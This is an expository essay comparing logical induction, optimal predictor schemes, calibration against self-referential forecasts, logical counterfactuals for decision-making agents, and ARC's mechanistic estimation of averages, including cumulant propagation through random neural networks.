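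These figures also limit what each trader can win. The copy of the kth trader with budget b can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, that is about $98,000. If this trader earns ten cents each time the market underprices a theorem, the bound allows nearly a million such mistakes. A trader with a 20-bit program might be roughly the millionth on a list ordered by program length, and its bound would have about 300,000 digits.

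### Guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their guarantees from the criterion, usually by describing a trader who would profit if the guarantee failed. For instance, the price of every sentence must converge. If a price kept moving between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader holding at most one share at a time could buy below 40, sell above 60, and gain at least 20 cents on each swing. The limiting prices are also coherent, so the prices of theorems converge to $1 and the prices of undecidable sentences form a proper probability distribution.

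The price of a sentence that the theory doesn't refute can't go to 0. If it did, a trader with $1 could spend at most 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 1/2, at most 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The shares would never cost more than $1 in total, but in any world where the sentence is true each would be worth $1, so their total value would grow without limit.

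Other guarantees concern sentences that are still too hard to settle. Consider a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this in general. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program would eventually prove it. The sentence's price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the program finishes running far later. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 90 cents, wait for the proof and repeat. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" on day n also add up to nearly $1.

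Logical induction also assigns probabilities that match frequencies, which inductive coherence doesn't guarantee. Suppose the nth sentence in a list claims that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows enormously fast with n. If the traders have no method for selecting digits that are 7 noticeably more or less often than a tenth of the time, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price stays near 10 cents until the market can settle the sentence, and then goes to $0 or $1.

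Late answers make calibration harder to guarantee. If one distant digit of π decides a billion consecutive sentences, 50 cents is the right price for each, but they will turn out to be all true or all false. On a selection of sentences, the average gap between price and truth is guaranteed to converge to 0 only if the frequency of true sentences converges, or if each result becomes available before the next sentence is priced. Otherwise the gap keeps returning close to 0 but may not stay there.

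The market prices a general statement differently from its instances. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a calculation can prove it for each even number, so the prices of successive instances approach $1. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, its own price stays below $1 however many instances the process has confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also become certain of a general statement from enough confirmed instances, a property some authors have wanted.

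### Running time and convergence

The criterion limits the traders to polynomial time but not the market maker, whose search is very slow. With just 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^40 possible price lists, and testing each one requires checking a million combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

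They also prove that no computable function can give, for every theorem and every price level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a function would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking for a price that is still too low after the stated day. If the sentence is provable, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price stays below some level under $1, so the check will find a price that is too low. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations. The result concerns a bound for all sentences at once, and doesn't rule out useful rates for a narrower class.

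As with Kosoy and Appel's estimators, the criterion does not constrain any particular forecast. The market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price on day 23 to 0.

### A limit on beating one's own class

The market maker needs more time than the traders because of a limitation that applies to predictors in general. A predictor's score on a sequence of bits is the probability that it gets the first n bits all correct. One predictor dominates another if its score never falls below some fixed fraction of the other's score. Among predictors that take at most a constant times 2^n steps for bit n, where the constant may differ between predictors, none dominates all the others.

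Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n. Take a sequence whose nth bit can be computed in g(n) × 2^n steps but looks like a coin flip to anyone with less time. A predictor that takes 3 × 2^n steps has to guess the bits at positions divisible by 16. A second predictor that takes 4 × 2^n steps can compute the bits at positions that 2 divides exactly four times, which are 16, 48, 80 and so on. It gets each of these right, while the first predictor has a one-half chance, so the ratio of their scores doubles every 32 positions. The ratio is about a thousand after 320 bits and grows without limit. The second predictor's time is still a constant times 2^n, and the same argument works for any constant in place of 3.

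The argument does not rule out a predictor that dominates every rival whose time limit grows more slowly than its own. A logical inductor has this kind of advantage over its traders. Predictor schemes address the problem with their budget and a more lenient score. In the example, the rival's extra time improves its forecast of one bit in 32, which lowers the average squared error by 0.008, and the next extension of the same kind lowers it by half as much. The sum of these gains is finite, so they become negligible as the budget grows.

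### Two standards of good forecasting

| | Optimal predictor scheme | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A class with a distribution over it | Every sentence of a formal theory |
| Standard | Average squared error, at growing sizes and budgets | Traders' total profit over all days |
| Competitors | Estimators with any polynomial time limit | Traders with any polynomial time limit |
| Own running time | Polynomial in size and budget | Finite each day, with no stated limit |
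| Source of information | Advice, or a sampler | Theorems published over time |
| Random bits | Usually | None |

Where both theories apply, they mostly agree. Both assign a probability of about one half to bits that no efficient method can predict, and a probability near one to patterns that hold throughout a class, whether or not anyone has proved them. Logical induction also assigns probabilities to open conjectures and undecidable sentences, for which no sampler could supply answers. It doesn't need a distribution over questions, but its guarantees apply to sequences of sentences, and a single sentence belongs to many sequences.

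Predictor schemes give more information about efficiency than logical inductors do, because an optimal scheme has to obey the same kind of time limit as its competitors, but someone must supply the advice or a sampler. A logical inductor can be built for any theory whose axioms a program can list. It avoids coin flips because it waits for proofs instead of sampling random cases, and searches exhaustively instead of randomly. Both methods take far more time than the sampling they replace.

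The bettor would do better with an estimator for the number plate, because it can generate seven-digit numbers, factorise them and learn from the results in seconds. Only the logical inductor gives a probability that an odd perfect number exists, but nobody can say on which day that probability would become a good guide.

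## Computations that depend on the forecast

The number 7614829 is composite whatever credence the bettor gives that claim. But a programmer can write a program that runs the forecaster and produces an output that depends on the forecast. That output is still fixed once the forecaster's code is fixed, but the forecaster can no longer treat it as independent of its forecast.

### A program that runs its forecaster

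Take any deterministic forecaster with a time limit. A second program, D, contains a copy of the forecaster's code and works as follows:

1. Write out D's own code. (A standard trick in computability theory lets a program do this without an endless regress.)
2. Run the forecaster on the question "Does this program output 1?"
3. Output 1 if the forecast is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

If the forecast p is below 1/2, D outputs 1 and the squared error is (1 − p)², which is more than 1/4. If p is 1/2 or more, D outputs 0 and the squared error is p², which is at least 1/4. The best forecast is therefore exactly 1/2, with an error of 1/4, even if the forecaster's designer understands D perfectly.

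D takes only slightly longer to run than the forecaster, so anyone with a little more time can compute the answer. The forecaster can't finish running D, because D's running time includes the forecaster's.

This doesn't contradict the theory of optimal estimators, which fixes the questions before comparing estimators. If P is a deterministic polynomial-time estimator, another estimator can run P on each of these questions, reverse the result and make no errors. The second estimator is therefore optimal for questions built out of P, and P is not. The problem arises when the questions change depending on which estimator is answering them.

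If the forecaster faces a new version of D every day, it is also miscalibrated. The answer is 1 on every day it forecasts 30% and 0 on every day it forecasts 70%. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of 1s always differs from that forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

### Weather that reacts to the forecast

Statisticians met the same problem in weather forecasting. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. He doubted that any such forecaster would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather, but did not rule it out.

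*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) rules this out. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), where f(x) never equals x. For example, f might add one half to every forecast up to 1/2 and subtract one half from every higher one. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. The program D is the extreme case, in which f takes only the values 0 and 1.

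Dawid's theorem still holds, because it describes what the forecaster expects, and a forecaster who says 30% doesn't expect rain on 80% of such days. Oakes reports Dawid's observation that the forecaster also can't correct future forecasts to make up for past miscalibration without giving up coherence.

Nature's rule f must contain a jump. If f were continuous, then because f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, f(x) would equal x for some x from 0 to 1, and a forecast of x would be right. In the example the jump is at 1/2, as it is for D. A forecaster can deal with the jump by hiding which side of it the forecast is on, or by agreeing to be judged in a way that ignores small differences between forecasts on either side of it.

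### Hiding the forecast

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration against any sequence of answers by choosing forecasts partly at random. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Hart and Foster derive this and related results from the single idea of choosing forecasts so that the expected track record improves whatever the answer is.

A simple version for yes-or-no questions uses only the eleven forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster keeps a record of the gap, meaning the share of "yes" answers on the occasions when it made that forecast, minus the forecast. An unused forecast has a gap of 0. Each day it does the following:

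1. If some forecast has a gap of exactly 0, use it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one has been too low, with a gap of a, and the higher one too high, with a gap of −b. There must be such a pair, because 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low.
3. Choose the lower one with probability b/(a + b) and the higher one with probability a/(a + b).

A "yes" makes the record worse if the forecaster chose the lower forecast and better if it chose the higher one, and a "no" does the opposite. The probabilities in the third step make the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, so the opponent gains almost nothing by picking one answer over the other. After T days, the expected average of the squared gaps, weighted by how often the forecaster used each forecast, is at most

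0.0025 + 11(1 + ln T)/T.

After a million days, the second term is below 0.0002. The first term corresponds to a typical gap of five percentage points, which is half the distance between neighbouring forecasts. A finer grid makes this term smaller.

The opponent may know the forecaster's code, its whole record and the probabilities in the third step, but it must choose the answer without seeing which forecast the coin flips picked. If D receives a copy of the forecaster's random bits, it can reproduce the forecast and contradict it every time, as it would with a deterministic forecaster. The averaging argument, by which some fixed string does as well as random bits, fails here because D would also contain that string and could reproduce the forecast from it.

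Suppose instead that D has to run the forecaster with its own coin flips. After trying each of the eleven forecasts once, the forecaster chooses at random between 40% and 50%, and in the long run it forecasts 40% on about 45% of the days. D's run follows the same probabilities. D therefore outputs 1 on about 45% of the days, whichever forecast the real run produces, so both forecasts are off by about five percentage points.

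The forecasts are now close to calibrated, but they are no more accurate. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Calibeating*, point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and argue for also judging forecasts by the Brier score. This is the sum of the calibration score (the average squared gap above) and a refinement score, which measures how much the answers vary among days with the same forecast. The two kinds of forecaster compare as follows against D.

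| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chooses at random between 40% and 50% | 0.002 | 0.248 | 0.25 |

D outputs 0 every time, so anyone who hears the first forecaster's "50%" can bet on 0 and win. The second forecaster's errors look random, and hearing its forecast gives a bettor practically no advantage over someone who knows only the long-run frequency of 45%. Random bits therefore protect the forecaster from being exploited, but they don't reduce its squared error.

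Foster and Hart also give a deterministic method for correcting another forecaster's calibration without losing the information in its forecasts. If a forecaster always outputs 50%, a correction of this kind would soon change the forecast to 0, which is correct. The corrected forecaster would stop being correct if D began to run it instead of the original.

### Blurring the groups

Ordinary calibration puts forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1% in different groups. Smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts continuously, so these two count almost equally in any average that includes either. Hart and Foster say they showed in 2018 that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration.

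For yes-or-no questions, the forecaster can compute a weighted sum of its past errors (answer minus forecast) for each possible forecast x, giving more weight to past forecasts closer to x. If the weights vary continuously with x, so does the sum. When the sum is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, it must be 0 at some x in between, and the forecaster chooses that x. If the sum isn't positive at x = 0, the forecaster chooses 0, and if it isn't negative at x = 1, it chooses 1. Whichever answer is correct, the new error can't increase any existing bias in the weighted errors at the chosen forecast.

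The forecasts involve no coin flips, so the opponent may see each one before choosing the answer. Against D, smooth calibration forces nearly all the forecasts close to 1/2, because neighbouring forecasts anywhere else would all be wrong in the same direction. Near 1/2, the answer is 1 when the forecast is slightly below 1/2 and 0 when it is slightly above, and these opposite errors have to balance.

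The weakness of smooth calibration is that anyone who can tell a forecast of 49.99% from one of 50.01% still knows the answer every time. Whether this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone who bets whenever the forecast is below 1/2 acts on the difference that smooth calibration ignores, while someone who gradually raises the stake as the forecast falls gets fair odds.

### Sentences about their own price

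Logical induction reaches the same compromise without coin flips, because its traders can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at a particular price. Garrabrant and colleagues test it on sentences such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Kurt Gödel's method of self-reference makes it possible to write such sentences in the language of arithmetic.

If the price on day n is 70 cents, the sentence is true and each share will be worth $1, so a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 90 cents. A trader who kept finding such prices on later days could make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

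The share of true sentences keeps returning close to 80%, because otherwise traders could profit by always buying or always selling. If it settles there, the average squared error is 0.16, the same as for 80% forecasts of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Once day n has passed, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the price exactly and determine whether the sentence is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend with a high-precision brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80% and makes it false, but if you become confident that it's false, your probability falls below 80% and makes it true. Your probability ends up so near 80% that you can't predict what the scanner will show.

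Whether a condition is sharp or blurred also affects how far the market trusts its own later prices. Normally, on the condition that a sentence's later price will be at least 95 cents, the market should already price it at 95 cents or more. But consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a certain later day is below 50 cents. On the condition that the later price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the market gives it a probability close to 0. On the condition that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, the market gives it a probability of about one half. The general theorem about self-trust holds only for blurred conditions like the second.

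A deterministic program can use such sentences in place of a coin. It computes the inductor's price for "this program goes left", then goes left if the price is below 50 cents and right otherwise. For large n, no efficient trader can profit by predicting the program's choices, though the choices may include long runs of lefts. The program's code and the inductor's determine every choice, but the inductor assigns the choices about the same probabilities as it would assign to flips of a fair coin.

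### What would happen if a program did something else

Forecasts about one's own output matter most to a program that uses them to choose. Such a program, usually called an agent, compares its possible outputs by estimating how good the consequences of each would be. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, for instance, judges an output by the utility to expect if the agent's algorithm produced it, where utility is a number that says how good an outcome is. The natural formula for output a is

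E[utility | output a] = E[utility × (1 if the output is a, otherwise 0)] / P(output a).

A deterministic agent in a given situation has only one output. For every other output the formula divides 0 by 0.

Formal logic doesn't help either. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and in fact takes the $5. "The agent takes the $10" is false, and in logic a false statement implies everything, including that the agent ends up with nothing. An agent that first found a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" would take the $5, which would make the statement true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present such what-if questions, which they call logical counterfactuals, as a promising subject for research.

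A logical inductor usually gives the untaken action a small positive probability, so its conditional probabilities are defined, but they can be wrong indefinitely. Suppose going left always wins and going right wins half the time. A trader can bet that the agent will lose if it goes left, with the bet called off if it goes right. As long as the agent avoids left, this trader never loses money and nothing corrects the inductor's estimate for going left. The usual remedy is exploration. The agent goes left whenever it assigns going left a probability below some small ε, and does the same for right. Its estimates for both actions then become accurate, but it takes the worse action about a fraction ε of the time.

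### When the condition is unpredictable

Optimal estimators can define these conditional estimates without requiring the agent to have taken the other action. Kosoy and Appel consider a class of questions on which some condition C holds for a share c. Here, each question describes a decision, and C says that the agent outputs a. Conditioning on C makes sense over the whole class, because the agent outputs a on some of the questions, but it is unclear what the conditional estimate means on a question where C is false. Two inexploitable estimators for the questions where C is true agree, on average, on those questions, but in general they need not agree on the others.

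Theorem 5.4 of their paper shows that they do agree elsewhere if the failure of C is hard to predict. Let R be an inexploitable estimator of whether C holds, and suppose that its output never falls below s × c, where s is a positive number. For two conditional estimators P and Q, apart from a constant factor in the margin δ,

average of (P − Q)² over all questions ≤ (1/s) × [average of (P − Q)² where C holds + δ/c].

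In the proof, an opponent can run both P and Q and trade against R in proportion to (P − Q)². If P and Q agreed wherever C was true but often disagreed where it was false, a large disagreement would show that C was false. The opponent could then profit by selling contracts on C at R's price, which is impossible because R is inexploitable.

Suppose the agent with the two notes takes the $10 if a hard-core bit is 1 and the $5 if it is 0. An estimator that is given only the published strings assigns each output probability 1/2, so c is 1/2 and s is 1. On the questions where the agent takes the $10, the rule "answer 10" is always right. Any conditional estimator for "takes the $10" must therefore give about 10 on nearly all the questions, including those where the agent takes the $5. This is the common-sense answer, and Kosoy and Appel show that it holds whenever an efficient algorithm can work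 out the right value on the assumption that C is true.

If the questions also contain the string from which the bit is computed, an estimator can predict which note the agent will take. R is then close to 0 on half of the questions, no useful s exists, and a conditional estimator may return any value on that half.

An earlier post, *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, gave a sufficient condition for this kind of stability. Kosoy and Appel relate their version to the paradoxes of decision theory, since it gives well-defined answers to "what if" questions that are meaningless in formal logic. Stability is weaker than correctness. It ensures that different optimal estimators give the same answer about the untaken action, but a further argument is needed to show that an agent should act on that answer.

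### Random algorithms

The problem of the program D returns when agents use estimators to predict themselves and each other, because the function to be estimated then depends on the estimators. Kosoy and Appel report that they can construct whole systems of optimal estimators for such functions, though they omit the proof from the paper. The construction needs random advice, meaning a string drawn from a probability distribution rather than fixed in advance, because it uses a fixed-point theorem that requires a space without gaps. Probability distributions over strings form such a space, unlike the strings themselves. Even when no single string gives forecasts that fit the answers they bring about, a suitable mixture of strings can exist.

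Random advice makes the agent's output random too, so in 2016 Kosoy proposed a definition of counterfactuals for random algorithms. The formula for conditional expectation gives poor answers here, even though every output now has a positive probability and the formula never divides by 0. Suppose one of two logical possibilities is true, and the agent gives each a credence of one half. Output a is worth 10 and output b is worth 5. In one possibility the agent outputs a with probability 0.9, for an average utility of 9.5, and in the other with probability 0.1, for an average of 5.5. An estimator that uses only these averages, and weights each possibility by how likely it makes each output, gets 9.1 for a and 5.9 for b instead of 10 and 5.

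Kosoy's definition fits a straight-line rule instead. It looks for the values A and B that best explain the utilities, in the sense of least squared error, as A times the probability of a plus B times the probability of b. Here both equations hold exactly,

0.9A + 0.1B = 9.5 and 0.1A + 0.9B = 5.5,

and the solution is A = 10 and B = 5. For a deterministic agent, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the method gives the ordinary conditional expectation.

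If the first possibility were the only one, the usual formula would return 9.5 for both outputs, although one is twice as good as the other. Kosoy's method would have one equation with two unknowns, and so no unique solution. The output probabilities therefore have to vary from one possibility to another, as well as all being positive. Kosoy proved an analogue of Theorem 5.4 in which the margin of error depends on how much they vary. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that measures this variation is at least 1/γ, the margin grows by a factor of up to γ⁵, which is 100,000 when γ is 10.

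### Pseudorandom exploration

Kosoy's other proposal of 2016 keeps the agent deterministic and replaces its coin flips with pseudorandom bits that the estimator can't distinguish from chance. Suppose these bits select 1% of the questions, and on those the agent uses a further pseudorandom bit to choose between a and one other output. Even if the agent never chooses a otherwise, the estimator has to assign a probability of about 0.005 to a on every question. In Theorem 5.4, c is then 0.005 and s is about 1, so the conditional estimates are stable everywhere, but dividing δ by c makes it 200 times larger. An agent that explores less often loses less utility by exploring, but the estimates become less reliable.

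A low rate of exploration can also fail on part of the class. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor, and its probability of exploring shrinks to 0 at a rate that is quick to compute. It may never explore on some sparse but easily described set of days, and its beliefs about those days can stay wrong. To avoid this, it has to explore infinitely often on every such set, which is possible even if the share of days on which it explores goes to 0.

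More exploration doesn't always improve the answer, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* uses a decision problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. In a typical version, a predictor with little computing power puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did.

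The predictor can't foresee random exploration, so exploring doesn't change what it puts in the closed box. The agent therefore estimates that taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more than taking one. The agent takes both, the predictor expects this, and the closed box is empty. An agent that reliably took one box would have got the million. The estimates are accurate for random deviations, but the agent needed to know the results of a policy that the predictor could foresee.

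The post suggests exploring predictably. The agent decides early on whether to explore, at a stage when the predictor can follow the decision, and compares its actions using the beliefs it has at that stage. When it explores by taking one box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box, so taking one box looks better. But the agent can't use anything it works out later. If a bonus sometimes makes taking both boxes worthwhile, and the agent learns about the bonus only after the early stage, its comparison leaves the bonus out. The post tries to combine the early and late beliefs, but its author later wrote that the post has major flaws and that the theorem holds only for a modified construction.

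Pseudorandom bits don't avoid this problem. Theorem 5.4 requires that the estimator can't predict the agent's output, but the reward in Agent Simulates Predictor depends on that output being predicted. If the weak predictor can't predict the bits, the agent's estimates have the same distortion as with real coin flips.

Pseudorandomness also depends on the estimator's limits. The agent has to compute the bits, so an estimator that knows its code and has somewhat more time can compute them too, unless they depend on a secret that the question doesn't reveal. Once the estimator can compute them, R drops to 0 on the questions where the agent won't output a, and the theorem no longer implies anything about those questions. This is a particular problem for predictor schemes, whose budget grows without limit. At a fixed problem size, an estimator with a large enough budget can predict the output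 of any generator whose seed it can see or search for. The agent would therefore have to use harder generators as the budget rose, whereas real coin flips made after the forecast stay unpredictable at any budget.

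## Estimating an average without sampling

Monte Carlo sampling needs nothing from a computation except its outputs. Somebody who can also read the computation can sometimes get the average far more cheaply. Let Z be a random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that a program returns Z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is

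∫₀^∞ z × e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The variance of a single output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341, so the average of N draws has a standard error of √(0.341/N). Reducing that error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 draws, while the formula gives the average exactly.

Most programs chain thousands of steps, and nobody has a formula for the whole chain. The alternatives to plain sampling either use the sampled values more carefully or approximate the chain one step at a time.

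### Where the points fell

In *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* (1987), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan objected that a Monte Carlo estimate ignores where the sampled points fell, because it is the plain average of the recorded values. Suppose we want the average height of an unknown curve f between 0 and 1, and three random points land at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Evaluating f at 0.1 a second time adds no information, yet Monte Carlo gives f(0.1) a weight of 2/3 and f(0.9) a weight of 1/3.

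In his alternative, Bayesian quadrature, you start with credences about the whole curve. These are usually given by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that specifies how closely the heights at any two points are related. You then evaluate f at some points, update your credences, and report the expected value of the average. This estimate is a weighted sum of the recorded heights, with weights that depend on your prior and the positions of the points.

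If you expect the curve to wander like a random walk, your best guess is a straight line between neighbouring known points and a flat line beyond the outermost ones. For the three points above, f(0.1) and f(0.9) each get a weight of one half in the estimated average. If the points had been at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weights would have been 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45.

Bayesian quadrature doesn't need random bits. With a fixed prior of this kind, your remaining uncertainty about the average depends only on where the points are, so you can choose good positions before evaluating anything. In the max(0, Z) example, you can multiply the output by the height of the bell curve and join 26 evenly spaced points from 0 to 4 with straight lines. The area under the lines is 0.398, within 0.001 of the right answer.

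The method's weakness is its dependence on the prior. Its error estimate can be badly wrong if the function is rougher than the prior assumes, whereas Hoeffding's bound for Monte Carlo holds for every function with bounded outputs. Finding the weights for N points also takes around N³ steps in general, and grids become too large to use when there are many inputs. A grid of 26 values for each of 256 inputs would have about 10^362 points.

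Bayesian quadrature also treats f as a black box. Someone who can read the program has more information, but needs a rule for handling the parts that would take too much computation to work out.

### Presuming independence

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed such a rule in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). If you have estimates of the averages of X and Y, and no argument that the two are related, you should estimate the average of X × Y as the product of the two averages. If someone later points out a relation, you add a correction for it. Filan (2023) describes the paper's subject as formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning.

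Pairs of primes that differ by 2 show how this works. Near the number on the plate, 7614829, about 6.3% of numbers are prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for 0.063² of all n, or about 4.0 in a thousand. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 8.0. They also leave different remainders when divided by 3, so they are less likely than independent numbers to both avoid being multiples of 3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4 to give 6.0. The same correction for 5 gives 5.6, and G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood's formula, which corrects for every prime, gives 5.3.

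Each figure is a reasonable estimate for somebody who has noticed only the facts behind it, as 24% was for the bettor. None is a proof, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a single algorithm that could take any precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about it, and revise its estimate in this way. They left open whether such an algorithm exists.

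ARC calls these estimates mechanistic because they are based on how the computation works, not on its outputs for sampled inputs. The term has no formal definition, but a researcher at ARC gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The researcher illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

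Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. The Monte Carlo estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04. For the mechanistic estimate, you assume that the two scores are equally common and different numbers' scores are unrelated. You then expect the unchecked scores to add up to 0, whatever the first 1,000 were, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or 0.00000004. If the scores do behave like separate coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

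One can check the first thousand numbers or a random thousand. In this example, choosing the numbers at random doesn't justify any conclusion about the ones left unchecked.

The presumption can also fail badly. Suppose a program with 100 input bits always outputs 1, but you presume its average output is 0. After checking 100 inputs, you would estimate 100/2^100, while sampling would correctly give 1. To do as well as sampling, you need to be given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

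### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that a suitable explanation always exists. Its matching sampling principle concerns functions M(θ, c, x), where θ is a description of the function, c is a context and x is a random input. For every such family there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

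1. The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the function.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the function's output. This is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
3. The estimator is mechanistic.

The explanation π is a form of advice, which here can depend on the function but not on the context. ARC added the context because otherwise π could just contain the answer.

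Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, while a simple calculation that presumes independence gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. ARC considers two possible causes. One is that different parts of the circuit use the same input. For instance, "a and b are both 1, and b and c are both 1" is true for one input in eight, but treating the two halves as independent gives one in sixteen. An explanation given as advice can identify the shared input.

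The other possible cause is chance. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 settings. The explanation should then include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check the settings itself. If it has time to check 512 of them, it counts the 1s among those and assumes that half of the remaining settings give a 1. For a typical circuit of this kind, its expected squared error is 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. The improvement is only a factor of four, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage when the function has a lot of structure.

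The principle would also apply to more refined sampling methods, such as those that draw more inputs from the region where the output varies most and reweight the results. We can treat any sampling method that is right on average as a function of its random coin flips. The average of this function is the number we want, and its variance is the method's expected squared error. By the principle with ε = 1, a mechanistic estimate can match that error in about the time the method takes to run once. The argument has a gap, because the principle allows a different estimator for each family of functions, and its constants might get worse as the sampling methods get more complicated.

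ARC compares its reasoning to Yudkowsky's case against randomised algorithms, but is more precise about what knowledge should replace randomness and who supplies it. The principle wouldn't settle whether P = BPP, because a mechanistic estimator is given the explanation instead of having to find it, and may still use randomness.

I think the third condition is the weakest part. Sampling satisfies the other two, so the principle would be trivial without it. The principle's content therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined. ARC answers that its researchers agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to work on particular cases.

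ARC also proposes a stronger version for functions produced by a known process, such as training a neural network, because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In this version, a second algorithm that is given the same random bits as the process and takes about as long should be able to produce the explanation. The easiest case is a function with random parameters, where there should be nothing to explain.

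### Random networks, one layer at a time

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. Each hidden layer takes n numbers, forms n weighted sums of them and applies a fixed function, here max(0, z), to each sum z. The output is one more set of weighted sums. Wu and colleagues draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and must estimate each output's average over independent standard normal inputs.

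Their method, cumulant propagation, follows a summary of the numbers' distribution through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. (A covariance measures how far two numbers rise and fall together.) Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The version that stops at the second order works as follows:

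1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.
2. Work out the means, variances and covariances of the next layer's weighted sums. This is ordinary matrix multiplication.
3. Treat each sum as normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean of max(0, z) is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance.
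4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of sums by the probability that the first sum is positive and by the probability that the second is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining hidden layer, then report the means of the output sums.

The method doesn't run the network on any inputs. When μ is 0 and σ is 1, the formula in step 3 gives 0.399, as in the first example. For a network with one hidden layer, the answer is exact because weighted sums of normal inputs are normal. In later layers the sums are only roughly normal, and the method treats every cumulant it doesn't track as 0.

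Step 4 is also an approximation. If two sums have mean 0, variance 1 and a covariance of 0.1, Step 4 gives a covariance of 0.025 after the max function, while the true value is 0.0258. This error shrinks as the network gets wider, because the covariance between two different sums is typically about 1/√n. A sum's variance, which is its covariance with itself, doesn't shrink, so using the same approximation for it would leave an error at any width. Step 3 therefore calculates the variance separately.

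Versions that track higher orders need a similar adjustment for every cumulant in which the same number appears more than once. When the highest order is odd, they also need one extra figure summarising the next order. Wu and colleagues found that without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

### How much faster it is

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² steps at width n, so the total time grows as n²/ε². The time for the best version of cumulant propagation grows as n/ε². If the constant factors were the same, cumulant propagation would be 256 times faster than sampling at a width of 256.

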